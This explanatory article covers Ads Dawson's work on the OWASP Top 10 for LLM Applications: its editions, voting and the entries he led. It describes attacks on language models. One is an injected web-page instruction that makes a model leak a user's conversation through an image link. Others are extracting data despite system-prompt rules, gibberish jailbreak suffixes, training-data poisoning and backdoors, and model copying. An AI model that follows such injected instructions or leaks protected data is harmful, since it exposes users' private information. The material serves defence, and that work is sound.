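# Ads Dawson's role in building the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications

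## The list, its editions and Dawson's posts in the project

The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications is a ranked list of the ten security risks that its volunteer authors consider most serious in software built on large language models (LLMs). LLMs are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce text. LLM applications include customer-service chatbots and assistants that read a user's email. Steve Wilson, a software executive, began the list in 2023, and the latest edition came out in August 2026. Ads Dawson, a security engineer, led the release of version 1.1 in October 2023 and was technical lead for the 2025 edition.

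### What OWASP's Top 10 lists are for

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that tries to improve software security through open-source projects and education, and everything it publishes is free. Jeff Williams, one of its founders, wrote the first OWASP Top 10, on the risks of web applications, when most developers knew little about securing websites. Other OWASP groups later used the format for other kinds of software.

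In the LLM project's code repository, OWASP calls the list a "standard awareness document" that gives newcomers a place to start and more experienced people a reference. The word "standard" can mislead, because the list sets no pass mark and an auditor could not certify a product against it. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* nonetheless called version 1.0 the first industry standard for language models. OWASP keeps its checkable requirements in the Application Security Verification Standard, and version 1.1 of the LLM list refers developers to it for details on validating a program's input and sanitizing its output.

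Each of the ten risks has an entry, which consists of a description, common examples, ways to prevent or limit the harm, attack scenarios and references. A candidate is a proposed risk that contributors have not yet voted in. The core team is the project's inner group of organisers, and an entry lead is the core team member in charge of revising one entry or candidate.

OWASP says in its introduction to the project that it created a separate list for LLMs because adoption was outpacing security practice. After chatbots reached the mass market in late 2022, businesses hurried to build language models into their operations and products, but developers who wanted to know the risks had only scattered material.

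There is also a technical reason, probably the better one. In conventional software, a developer can often stop malicious input by keeping commands and data apart. A database query, for instance, can have a fixed form in which the user's text fills one slot and cannot become a command. Language models take in the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside document as one run of natural language, with no such separation. For that reason OWASP (2023), in version 1.1, told developers that the model itself offers no foolproof defence against prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection has held first place in every edition.

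One scenario in version 1.1 describes an attack that requires no break-in and in which every component works roughly as designed. An attacker hides an instruction in the text of a web page. When a user asks an LLM application to summarise the page, the model reads the hidden instruction and follows it, adding to its answer an image whose web address contains a summary of the user's private conversation. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address to the attacker.

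Much of the rest of the list covers older weaknesses that attackers can now exploit through a language model. For example, if an application lets people query a database by chatting, a user can ask it to delete every table, and it will do so unless something checks the query the model writes. According to the project's introduction, the list overlaps with other OWASP lists and is meant to show how familiar flaws behave differently around a language model.

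Infosecurity Magazine remarked that two of the 2023 entries, Excessive Agency and Overreliance, can sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities. Excessive Agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and Overreliance means trusting its output without enough checking. Wilson replied that such threats become relevant because the models are based on human language. He also told the magazine that the list was for software developers, a smaller group than everyone who uses ChatGPT, because developers were the ones attaching critical systems and data to these models.

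### How the list began

Wilson tells the story in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*. In the spring of 2023 he looked for research on the security of language models. He found plenty on AI in general but very little organised work on LLMs, so he collected the papers and blog posts that existed and had ChatGPT summarise them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few examples from OWASP's current list for web applications and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in the same format.

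Wilson found the result interesting enough to send to Williams. Williams was chief technology officer of Contrast Security, a software security company, and Wilson was its chief product officer. Wilson did not mention that a machine had written most of the draft. He wanted to know whether Williams, who had written the original Top 10, would find the list novel and worth pursuing, and Williams encouraged him.

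Infosecurity Magazine also reported in August 2023 that Wilson worked alone on this version 0.1 over one weekend, and that the OWASP foundation approved the project in May. The single weekend is compatible with his spring of reading if he used it to turn that reading into a draft.

After that, the project quickly grew beyond one man's work. OWASP (2023) published draft 0.5 in July, about a month after the group formed. By then the group had over 370 members, more than 100 of them active contributors. By version 1.0 it had nearly 500 experts, with over 125 active. It is hard to tell how much of the ChatGPT draft survived, because the group chose the ten risks in version 1.0 through a month of proposals and several rounds of voting.

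### The editions and Dawson's titles

| Edition | Published | Dawson's recorded post |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | No title; contributor to the drafts that preceded it, apparently in the core team |
| Version 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | "v1.1 Release Lead & Vulnerability Entries Lead" |
| 2025 edition | 18 November 2024 | "V2 Top 10 List Lead" (April 2024, during drafting); "Technical Lead & Vulnerability Entries Lead" (on publication) |
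| 2026 edition | 3 August 2026 | None in OWASP's announcement or among the project page's workstream leads |

The evidence for Dawson's involvement in version 1.0 comes from its drafts. Draft 0.5, which Wilson alone signed, lists him as a contributor, as does draft 0.9, the last that OWASP (2023) issued before the release. Both lists mark the core team in blue. Dawson appears to be one of its fourteen members, who include Wilson, though Infosecurity Magazine put the core team at 15. The slide version of 1.0 that OWASP (2023) released on 1 August has no credits.

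Dawson's first recorded titles in the project date from October 2023, when he signed the introduction to version 1.1 as release lead and vulnerability entries lead, below Wilson, the project lead. The contributor list gives his employer as Cohere, which develops language models of the kind that the Top 10's readers build on. *Guarding LLM and NLP APIs* (2023), MLOps Community's page for a talk he gave that November, lists him as a senior security engineer at the company.

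It is less clear what a release lead did. Version 1.1 has a section headed "About Version 1.1", but it repeats word for word the paragraphs on how the list relates to other OWASP lists, without describing the changes. A comparison with version 1.0 (OWASP, 2023) shows that the ten risks and their order stayed the same, but the entries were revised. For example, the entry on insecure output handling gained a paragraph distinguishing it from Overreliance, and the one on prompt injection gained advice to check a model's inputs and outputs by hand from time to time. Version 1.1 also softens the claim that human approval of sensitive actions "will mitigate" the opportunity for an indirect injection, changing the verb to "reduces". The introduction credits sub-teams with refining the entries, so his title alone is not enough to credit Dawson personally with any of these changes.

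In April 2024 OWASP announced the team for the next edition, then called version 2, which became the 2025 edition. Wilson would continue to set the project's overall direction, while Dawson took charge of the list itself as "V2 Top 10 List Lead". The announcement also placed Dawson in the core team, this time unambiguously. It named sixteen people and divided the work among them. Emmanuel Guilherme was responsible for the method for gathering data, Andy Smith for feedback, and Jason Ross for style and publishing. Dawson's post was the closest to the content of the list, but other people ran several of the processes that shaped it.

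The schedule in that announcement ended with publication on 1 October 2024. The document came out seven weeks later, on 18 November, and its page headers still read "v2.0". In the edition itself, OWASP (2024) opens with a "Letter from the Project Leads" over two signatures, Wilson's as project lead and Dawson's as technical lead and vulnerability entries lead. The letter explains the main changes:

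- Unbounded Consumption replaced the old denial-of-service entry and took in unexpected costs as well as outages.
- A new entry on vectors and embeddings, the numerical form in which software stores text for searching, answered requests for help with securing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG means supplying a model with documents fetched at the time of a question so that it can draw on them.
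- Another new entry covered the leaking of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Many developers had assumed that these stayed secret.
- Excessive Agency grew longer, because more applications now let models act on their own.

Dawson's co-signature on the letter, which lists him and Wilson as project leads, is the strongest evidence of his standing in the project. It is weaker evidence that he wrote the letter, because OWASP's press release of 19 November attributes to Wilson alone a statement that matches the letter's second paragraph almost sentence for sentence. Either man may have drafted the shared text, or someone else may have drafted it for both.

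Dawson is not among the named leaders of the 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) dates the document 3 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives 4 August and counts the edition as the third, presumably treating versions 1.0 and 1.1 as one. The edition was the first to weigh records of real incidents alongside practitioners' votes. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* identified its project leads as Wilson and Rock Lambros. OWASP's (2026) September press release on the edition quoted Wilson and did not mention Dawson. OWASP's current project page lists seven workstream leads, and Dawson is not one of them. He could still have contributed without holding a post, since OWASP credits the edition to hundreds of experts.

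His current employer is unclear. The 2025 edition gives his title but no employer. ISC2's *Ads Dawson*, an undated speaker biography from a membership body for security professionals, doesn't name one either. It describes him as the project's technical lead and as an AI security researcher and offensive security engineer, someone who attacks systems to find their flaws. It lists over 13 years of experience, and the MLOps Community page of November 2023 listed over 11, so the biography probably dates from 2025 or later.

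### Who founded the project

Two pages promoting Dawson's appearances credit him with helping to start the project. Synack, a security testing company, calls him "release lead and founding member" on the page for its podcast episode *Ads Dawson on developing the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models*. MLOps Community describes the project as "co-founded by Ads".

The phrase "founding member" comes from Synack, not OWASP, but it fits the dates if it means a member of the first team. OWASP thanked its "first expert team" in draft 0.5, and Dawson was on the contributor list, probably in the core group, when the project was about a month old.

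The evidence for "co-founded" is weaker. In his account of the list's origin, Wilson mentions only himself and Williams. OWASP credits the first version to Wilson in its repository, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that he wrote it alone. In the September 2026 press release, OWASP called Wilson the "Top 10 for LLM founder". The same release called Scott Clinton a "co-founder" of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, the larger body that now publishes the list. Clinton was already listed as lead for industry outreach in the April 2024 announcement, when the group widened its charter from language models to generative AI.

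The MLOps Community's wording could be defended if founding a project includes the work done soon after its first draft. The people who joined in the first weeks turned a weekend's work into something that hundreds of contributors could revise and vote on. Dawson helped to found the project in that sense, but so did a dozen or more others in the core team, and OWASP has not given any of them the title of founder for that work. Wilson's draft and Williams's encouragement both came before there was a team for Dawson to join.

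## How risks were proposed, voted on and cut to ten

OWASP used much the same procedure for the 2023 list and the 2025 edition. Volunteers wrote up far more risks than the list could hold, the group voted on them, and small teams edited the ones selected. The process took about two months for the first list and most of 2024 for the second.

### The first list, May to October 2023

The group gave itself eight weeks to publish a first version because developers had so little guidance. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company that covered the project on its blog, that he had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested, but 260 had signed up. He thought getting so many experts from different fields to agree on ten risks would be one of the biggest challenges.

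ReversingLabs also printed a first draft of the list, probably Wilson's version 0.1, for which ChatGPT had selected the risks. Only four of its ten headings lasted through the first month to draft 0.5 under the same or nearly the same name: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. The group dropped the other six or merged them into other entries, including inadequate sandboxing, inadequate AI alignment and improper error handling.

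According to OWASP's introduction to version 1.1, members brainstormed and wrote up 43 distinct threats that month, then cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. A sub-team checked the examples, advice and attack scenarios for each of the ten and put each one out for public review. The introduction doesn't include the number of rounds or any vote tallies.

OWASP counted over 370 members in draft 0.5, on 1 July, and over 440 by draft 0.9, when it also reported at least 12 experts in each sub-team. Membership was close to 500 when version 1.0 came out, roughly on schedule. The number of active contributors had stayed at just over 125 since draft 0.9, so most of the people who joined in the last weeks probably followed the work more than they contributed to it.

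OWASP said that draft 0.9 merged two of the earlier risks and added one that had narrowly missed draft 0.5. It did not name them, but the headings of the two drafts show which they were. Draft 0.5 had separate entries for Insecure Plugins (plugins are add-ons that connect a model to other software) and Permission Issues, which concerned plugins that fail to track who is authorised to do what. Draft 0.9 combined these into Insecure Plugin Design, which covers both unsafe inputs and weak access control. The added risk was Model Theft. Draft 0.9 also renamed Data Leakage to Sensitive Information Disclosure, Denial of Service to Model Denial of Service, and Supply Chain to Supply Chain Vulnerabilities.

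The ten headings then stayed the same through versions 1.0 and 1.1, so the group had settled which risks belonged on the list before Dawson took his first titled post, as release lead for version 1.1. The freelance writer John Mello, in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0*, describes that version as a light update. Besides the revised wording, its main addition was a diagram that shows how data moves through a typical LLM application and where each risk can arise. Prompt injection and denial of service, for instance, can both arise where outside requests reach the model.

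### Thirty-four candidates for the next edition

Preparations for the 2025 edition began with a survey on version 1.1. Wilson told Mello that more than 100 people had responded, about three quarters of them newcomers or followers of the project who were becoming active. Their main concern was data privacy. Wilson was surprised that security specialists also wanted more advice on safety and bias, which had not traditionally been their job. He said "everything is on the table", including how the project classified and ranked the risks.

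In April 2024 OWASP published a roadmap with a date for every step:

| Step | Planned dates in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Vote on existing entries | 15–30 April |
| Call for new entries | 15 May – 15 June |
| Vote on new entries | 16–30 June |
| Merging and selection | 15 July – 1 August |
| Data analysis and vote on ranking | 1 August – 1 September |
| Clean-up, layout and announcement | 1–30 September |
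| Publication | 1 October |

In its May newsletter, OWASP (2024) invited readers to submit candidates, and the editor, Krishna Sankar, said he would propose several himself. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), on the project's wiki, set out the rules. Contributors had to fill in a template completely, follow a naming convention and place the file in a shared folder. They could propose a new risk or a substantial rewrite of an existing entry.

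The call produced 34 candidates, which OWASP (2024) listed in its June newsletter as voting opened. Three were rewrites of Prompt Injection, Supply Chain Vulnerabilities and Overreliance. The others ranged from voice fraud and deepfakes to poor error handling. Several overlapped, with two on leaked system prompts, two on excessive use of computing resources and two on agents (models that take actions on their own). Sankar asked whether the Top 10 should become a Top 20 or even a Top 40.

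Votes are harder to interpret when candidates overlap. Two candidates that describe the same risk can split its votes, so each appears to have less support than the risk does. Someone then has to decide which candidates to combine, and the tallies alone don't provide enough information to do that.

In the results OWASP (2024) published in July, voters gave prompt injection very high priority, and agents, RAG and attacks on system prompts had all risen in importance. Sankar suggested dividing the material on system prompts among the existing entries for Sensitive Information Disclosure, Prompt Injection and Insecure Output Handling, but the finished edition gave the subject its own entry. Agents had two candidates and a discussion channel but did not get a separate entry. Their material fitted most naturally under Excessive Agency, a connection Sankar had already noted. The June vote therefore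 showed which subjects voters were worried about, but it did not decide whether each would become its own entry or part of another.

Most of the delay arose while the team was combining and rewriting candidates. The July newsletter still listed 1 October as the publication date. In September, OWASP (2024) reported a delay of about four weeks and 13 entries, two of which it was consolidating. On 27 September, the wiki set a deadline of 4 October for entry leads to finish their drafts. The last vote closed on 15 October, 44 days later than the roadmap had scheduled. Publication on 18 November was 48 days late, so final editing and layout added only four days to the delay.

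### From twelve candidates to ten

The wiki page of 27 September lists the entries that remained before the last cut, eight carried over from the 2023 list and four new candidates. Of the other two 2023 entries, the team had marked Insecure Plugin Design for removal, and Model Theft was missing from the table. According to Pillar Security's *Strengthening LLM Security*, parts of the plugin entry went into Excessive Agency, and the concerns about model theft went into Unbounded Consumption.

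The table below sets those twelve beside the final ranking, as given in HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*.

| Candidate in September 2024 | Origin | Place in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Carried over | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Carried over | 2 |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Carried over | 3 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Carried over, renamed | 4 |
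| Insecure Output Handling | Carried over | 5, as Improper Output Handling |
| Excessive Agency | Carried over | 6 |
| System Prompt Leakage | New | 7 |
| RAG | New | 8, as Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| Overreliance | Carried over | 9, as Misinformation |
| Unbounded Consumption | Carried over, renamed | 10 |
| Backdoor Attacks | New | No separate entry; Data and Model Poisoning covers backdoors |
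| Insecure Design | New | No separate entry and no clear successor |

On the wiki, OWASP told entry leads to avoid words such as "insecure" in titles, because a title should define a vulnerability. Insecure Output Handling therefore became Improper Output Handling, although the same page listed a new candidate called Insecure Design.

In its October newsletter, OWASP (2024) asked readers to choose up to ten of 12 candidates. That total matches the eight entries and four candidates on the wiki. The newsletter highlights RAG, Backdoor Attacks and System Prompt Leakage as new, but it does not mention Insecure Design and still refers to Insecure Plugin Design. That passage is weak evidence against the wiki, because it came from an informal comparison that Wilson had circulated, and Sankar joked that an AI might have written it. Insecure Design was probably the twelfth candidate.

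OWASP gave no vote counts in its October newsletter or in the November one announcing the release, so it is unclear how close Backdoor Attacks came to making the list. It is also unclear whether people voted against it because they thought the risk was minor or belonged in another entry.

The 2025 list still covers backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, which behaves normally until the trigger appears. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that poisoning can create a backdoor and that testers may struggle to detect it. Insecure Design is harder to trace because the June newsletter defined it so broadly, as the result of people developing or using applications with too little knowledge of AI products. That lack of knowledge could contribute to almost any risk on the list.

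In remarks that OWASP (2024) printed in November, Wilson said that overlap between entries had never bothered him, because the document was meant to make people think about risks, not to be a taxonomy of mutually exclusive issues. On that view, it matters less whether a proposed risk gets its own entry, as long as its content appears somewhere in the document.

### Dawson's part in running the process

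Dawson's work as list lead is most visible in the project's code repository during the call for new entries. Contributors submitted many of their files there as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone with the right permissions must accept, or "merge", before they become part of the shared files. According to the activity log of OWASP's repository, Dawson merged all 18 pull requests accepted between 20 and 25 May 2024.

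Eight of the 18 pull requests were Dawson's own. Six added candidate risks, and two were housekeeping for the data-gathering work, such as making Emmanuel Guilherme responsible for its files. The ten from other people concerned five candidates, three by Vaibhav Malik and one each by Ken Huang and Markus Hupfauer. Huang's candidate took four because he created the file, renamed it and corrected it twice.

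Merging a proposal is editorial work that puts a text where others can read and vote on it. The person who merges it does not become its author or necessarily agree with it. The timestamps suggest that Dawson was mostly checking that files were in order, if he was checking them at all. He merged one of Huang's updates 56 seconds after Huang created the branch, or working copy, that contained it. He merged one of his own candidates after 36 seconds, which left no realistic time for anyone else to review it. That was reasonable at a stage when the wiki's guidance to contributors was that there were "no limits" and the vote was still weeks away.

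Not every candidate went through Dawson. On 19 May Wilson added his own, on resource exhaustion, to the repository without a pull request. The log covers less than a week of the month-long call, so it doesn't show who handled the rest of the 34.

In April 2024 Dawson also opened a request on OWASP's issue tracker to automate the sorting of incoming issues. In July, after the core team met to discuss the voting results, Sankar credited him with capturing the key points for the newsletter. This places Dawson close to the decisions about merging candidates, but it does not show which of them were his or whether he argued for or against them.

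### What the votes measured

The voters were largely self-selected. OWASP invited anyone who wanted to contribute expertise to add themselves to the contributors page, through a notice on its wiki's home page, and publicised the votes in the project's own newsletter. These volunteers may know more about the subject than the average developer, but they may also work for companies that sell protection against particular risks. Wilson told Mello that many survey responses mentioned an employer's interest in the project, and that many of these employers were new AI security companies.

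Campaigning was also open. Sankar, who led the RAG candidate, edited the September newsletter and asked readers to vote for RAG there, in what he called a "shameless plug". The other candidates' leads did not have the same platform in that issue. RAG might well have won a place anyway. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson called the resulting entry a "must-add" because some form of RAG had become the default design for business applications.

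The main weakness of the vote was that it measured opinions about risk rather than how often harm occurs, and adding more voters would not have fixed this. If 90 out of 100 voters chose prompt injection, readers still could not tell from the result whether the attack causes ten serious incidents a year or ten thousand.

In 2023 Wilson told ReversingLabs that he expected later versions to use more data from real breaches, as other OWASP lists did. In early 2024 he explained to Mello why that was difficult. The obvious source was CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, but its descriptions were poorly suited to language models' risks. A conventional application is either open to a given database attack or not, whereas every language model accepts untrusted text, so the useful questions are how vulnerable it is and to what.

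He also argued, with good reason, that asking experts could reveal emerging risks before they showed up in the data. Businesses had only just begun to adopt the technology, so a list based purely on past incidents would have missed a great deal.

OWASP tried to collect evidence for the 2025 edition by asking security teams to contribute data between 20 May and 30 June 2024. Sankar wrote in July that the data would form the basis of the new list. When the edition came out in November, he credited it to months of discussion and "two rounds of community voting". The 2026 edition compared incident records with the votes, and the two did not always match, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

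## The entries Dawson led or proposed

A week before the final drafts of the 2025 edition were due, OWASP listed on its wiki the entry lead for each of the twelve texts still in contention. Dawson led four: Sensitive Information Disclosure, Data and Model Poisoning, Unbounded Consumption, and the candidate Backdoor Attacks. Eight other people led one each, among them Wilson (Overreliance), Rachel James (Prompt Injection) and Ken Huang (Insecure Output Handling).

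These assignments are the best evidence of which entries Dawson worked on, but they don't make him the author. OWASP asked leads to improve their entries using community suggestions, discussion on the project's Slack, their own research and industry trends. A lead who did all this was both writing and editing other people's material.

Dawson seems to have been involved with these subjects since 2023. On the Synack podcast, recorded in mid-2024 while the project was accepting candidates, he said he had submitted "a few of the vulnerabilities that went into the top 10" and that contributors who did so naturally ended up managing them. MLOps Community wrote in November 2023 that he "owns" three entries: Training Data Poisoning, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Model Theft. That page is promotional, but it fits the later assignments. He still led the first two subjects in 2024, and the concerns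 about model theft went into Unbounded Consumption. All three of his 2025 entries are still on the 2026 list, in second, fifth and sixth place, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### Six candidates in four days

Dawson also proposed six candidate risks between 21 and 24 May 2024, according to the activity log of OWASP's repository. The log does not show what happened to them later, so the last column below is an inference from comparing each title with the finished edition.

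| Dawson's candidate | Accepted in May 2024 | Likely fate in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted resource consumption | 21 May | Became part of Unbounded Consumption |
| Adversarial inputs | 21 May | No entry; Prompt Injection covers one such attack |
| Model inversion | 21 May | Became an example in Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Insecure design | 23 May | No entry and no clear successor |
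| Improper error handling | 23 May | No entry; one piece of advice in Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Adversarial use of AI in cyber operations | 24 May | No entry and no clear successor |

The link is strongest for resource consumption, because Dawson led the finished entry on the same subject. But Wilson had filed a candidate on resource exhaustion two days earlier, and the 2023 list already had an entry on denial of service. Dawson's title was not new either. As he told Synack, unrestricted resource consumption is on OWASP's list of risks for application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send each other requests.

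Model inversion means working backwards from a model to its training data. The 2023 entry on sensitive information didn't mention it, but the 2025 entry does. Dawson probably added it, since he proposed the subject and led the entry, though another contributor could have.

The case for adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model go wrong, is weaker. In one scenario in the 2025 entry on prompt injection, an attacker gets past the model's safety measures by adding a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request. But that entry was James's, and its 2023 version already cited research on such strings, so the scenario could easily have come from there.

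The group had already dropped improper error handling once, from the first draft in 2023. Insecure design lasted longest as a separate candidate, but by September a contributor listed as John S. was leading it. The cyber operations candidate concerned attackers' own use of AI, and the name of its working copy mentions deepfakes. It may have been a poor fit for a list that helps developers secure their applications.

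None of the six is about backdoors, so it is unclear whether Dawson proposed the Backdoor Attacks candidate or only took charge of it.

### Data and model poisoning

Developers train a language model in stages, and an attacker can interfere with any of them. The model first learns from a large body of general text, called pre-training, and developers then adapt it to a narrower job with a smaller set of examples, called fine-tuning. The entry also covers embedding, the conversion of text into numbers. If false or malicious material gets into the data, the model may repeat it to users or behave as the attacker intended. In version 1.1, OWASP called this an integrity attack because it damages the model's ability to produce correct output.

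Dawson told Synack that developers who train models on huge public datasets don't own the data and "can't verify the integrity" of it. He gave the example of Common Crawl, an archive of much of the web. He also mentioned GitHub, which has some excellent code but also a lot of malware. A model trained on the malware could pass bad code on to programmers.

The 2023 version of this entry shows Dawson's involvement more clearly than the text of any other. To illustrate two kinds of attack, OWASP linked to flow diagrams in a summer 2023 folder of his talk materials. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the source of both attacks.

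Split-view poisoning works on datasets that consist of links. The content at a link can change after the dataset's compilers index it, so people who later download the dataset get something the compilers never saw. An attacker can arrange this by buying expired web domains that the dataset links to. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

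Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets that store copies of content. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker who knows roughly when an article will be copied can alter it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the change even if volunteers undo it on the site within minutes.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their main test used a fairly harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Even so, the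 result undermines the hope that a larger dataset will dilute the poison.

The 2025 entry is shorter and covers more. The new word "model" in its title reflects attacks that don't involve training data. In malicious pickling, for instance, an attacker hides code in a model file saved in Python's pickle format, and the code runs when someone loads the file. OWASP also added a scenario in which a backdoor lets an attacker bypass a login check, extract data or run hidden commands. The entry now also advises developers to keep a version history of datasets, so that they can spot tampering, and to store what users submit in a separate database, so that they can correct this data without retraining the model.

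The editing also introduced some errors. The 2025 text attributes split-view and frontrunning attacks to "model training dynamics", but both exploit the way people collect data before training starts. Version 1.1 explained that prompt injection can lead to poisoning if an application trains on what its users type. The 2025 version dropped that condition, so a reader could conclude that any injected prompt alters the model permanently. It also recommends federated learning for testing a model's robustness. Federated learning trains a model on data that stays on many separate machines, and it can make poisoning easier, because whoever controls one machine controls part of the training.

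### Sensitive information disclosure

OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers personal details, health and financial records, passwords, business secrets and legal documents. It also covers a model's training methods and source code if its owner keeps them private.

A model trained on customers' conversations may memorise a passage and leak it to a different customer, even if neither customer does anything wrong. An attacker can also search for such passages. OWASP's references include a Wired article about ChatGPT revealing sensitive data after users told it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

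Other leaks involve data the application fetches while running. A model with access to a whole document store can show one employee a file that only another should see. Error messages can also expose details of how a system works.

Model inversion is less direct. OWASP's example is Proof Pudding (CVE-2019-20634), a flaw in which disclosed training data helped attackers copy and invert a machine learning system, so that they could then get past email filters. OWASP cites the same flaw in the Unbounded Consumption entry, which Dawson also led, and a podcast episode with him, ChAI Chat's *AI Security and OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, lists it among its links. He may well have contributed the example.

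OWASP accepts that forbidding leaks in the system prompt, often a developer's first idea, helps a little, but warns that the model may not follow the rule and that prompt injection can get around it. Suppose a company's assistant can search personnel files and has an instruction never to reveal salaries. When an employee asks about a colleague, the colleague's salary is in the model's input, and only the instruction keeps it out of the answer. The employee can ask for the salary directly, ask who earns more than $100,000, or ask for the file as a poem, and the assistant will reveal salary information if the instruction fails even once.

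Checking the employee's permissions before the application fetches anything is safer, because the model then never receives the salary and no wording can get it out. That doesn't help with memorised training data, which is already in the model. Version 1.1 had a useful rule for that case, which was not to train a model on information that only the most privileged users may see if less privileged people will also use the model. The 2025 entry has only general advice to limit access to what each person needs. It adds several technical methods, such as putting random noise into data so that attackers can't pick out individuals, but no guidance on which to try first.

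### From denial of service to unbounded consumption

The 2023 entry, Model Denial of Service, covered attackers who make a model do so much work that other users get worse service. Much of it dealt with the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. For example, an attacker might keep sending inputs slightly too long for the window.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* instead starts from the underlying weakness, an application that lets people run its model without adequate limits. This can lead to outages or to what OWASP calls "denial of wallet", in which the service may keep working but its owner can't afford the bill. The project leads' letter presented costs as an addition. The 2023 entry had already mentioned them, but the 2025 edition treated running up costs as a separate kind of attack.

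Simple limits on requests can greatly reduce the cost of an attack. In a hypothetical case, a company pays $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for the model behind its chatbot. An attacker sends ten requests a second, each 100,000 tokens long, which costs the company $3 a second, or $10,800 an hour. If the company allows only one request a second and caps each at 5,000 tokens, the attack costs at most 1.5 cents a second, or $54 an hour.

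The lower request rate cuts the bill by a factor of ten and the cap on length by a factor of twenty. But if the limits apply to each user separately, an attacker with 200 accounts can push the bill back up to $10,800. The company therefore also needs a ceiling on its total spending, which is not explicitly among OWASP's fifteen recommendations. One of the fifteen, adding computing capacity automatically as demand rises, keeps the service running during an attack but can increase the bill.

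The larger change was to add model copying to the entry. An attacker can query a model many times and use the answers to train another that behaves much like it. This also depends on heavy use, so it makes sense to treat it alongside outages and costs. Dawson had made the same connection on the Synack podcast months before the edition appeared, saying that resource consumption and model theft could be "predominantly mitigated with traditional concepts, which is rate limiting". He therefore held the view behind the new entry while the team was still collecting candidates, though this doesn't prove that combining the two risks was his idea.

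Rate limits are probably a better defence against large bills than against copying. In the invented case, a limit of one request a second still allows the attacker 86,400 answers a day, which could be plenty for fine-tuning a smaller model. OWASP also suggests hiding the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words, since they help an attacker copy it, and watermarking its output so that the owner can detect unauthorised use.

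Some kinds of theft don't fit the new heading because they don't require sending the model any questions. The 2023 entry on model theft included attackers who break into a company's systems and disgruntled employees who leak a model. The 2025 entry still advises controlling access to stored models, but its examples no longer include a break-in or an insider.

### Dawson's approach to securing LLM applications

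Dawson's remark about rate limiting reflects his general approach of treating a language model much like any other service that a program can call. His slides with Jared Krause, *Language AI Security at the API level*, compared OWASP's risks for conventional software with their equivalents in machine learning. In Cohere's *The state of AI security* (2023), he warned that companies create new risks when they add language models to applications not built for them. He recommended both established web security standards and measures specific to machine learning.

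On the Synack podcast, Dawson advised companies to begin with threat modelling, "definitely from the design phase". Threat modelling means working out what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how. For a company adding a chatbot, his first question was "what exactly are you adding?" Most of the application still depends on ordinary network and infrastructure controls, and the model is another layer on top.

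Dawson, who was in charge of revising the Top 10, also said many of its entries were not "as contextual as I would like". He told companies not to use the list as a stopgap, and to develop their own internal frameworks and categories of risk, because some of the ten may not apply to them. He gave the example of model theft, which is a small concern for a company using a freely available model. Such a company has more to fear if it has connected the model to an internal database.

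Dawson discussed model theft again in an episode of ChAI Chat, as well as excessive agency and an Anthropic feature that lets a model operate a computer. The episode notes list only the topics, so they don't show whether he thinks ordinary API controls are enough for a model that acts on its own.

Dawson acknowledged to Synack that the comparison with APIs works less well for prompt injection. An attack on a database has to use the database's structured language, but an attack on a language model can use any wording, so developers can't list the dangerous inputs in advance. He likened prompt injection to fuzzing, in which testers send a program many varied inputs to see what breaks. This helps explain his interest in red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. Plushcap, summarising a Cohere article about him, reports that he wants red teams to include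 experts from several fields. A later podcast episode, Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks' *Continuous Red Teaming in the AI Era*, covers how to test AI applications continuously, because a yearly test was no longer enough. The episode is undated but gives his employer as Dreadnode.

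## How practitioners received the list and what incident data showed

### Who uses the list

The list is widely read, though many of its most visible readers sell AI security products. In its September 2026 press release, OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition within 48 hours. It also said the whole GenAI Security Project had over 30,000 LinkedIn members. Neither figure measures how many teams changed their software after reading the list. OWASP's project page offers the 2025 edition in Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Greek and Vietnamese, which suggests demand well beyond English-speaking countries.

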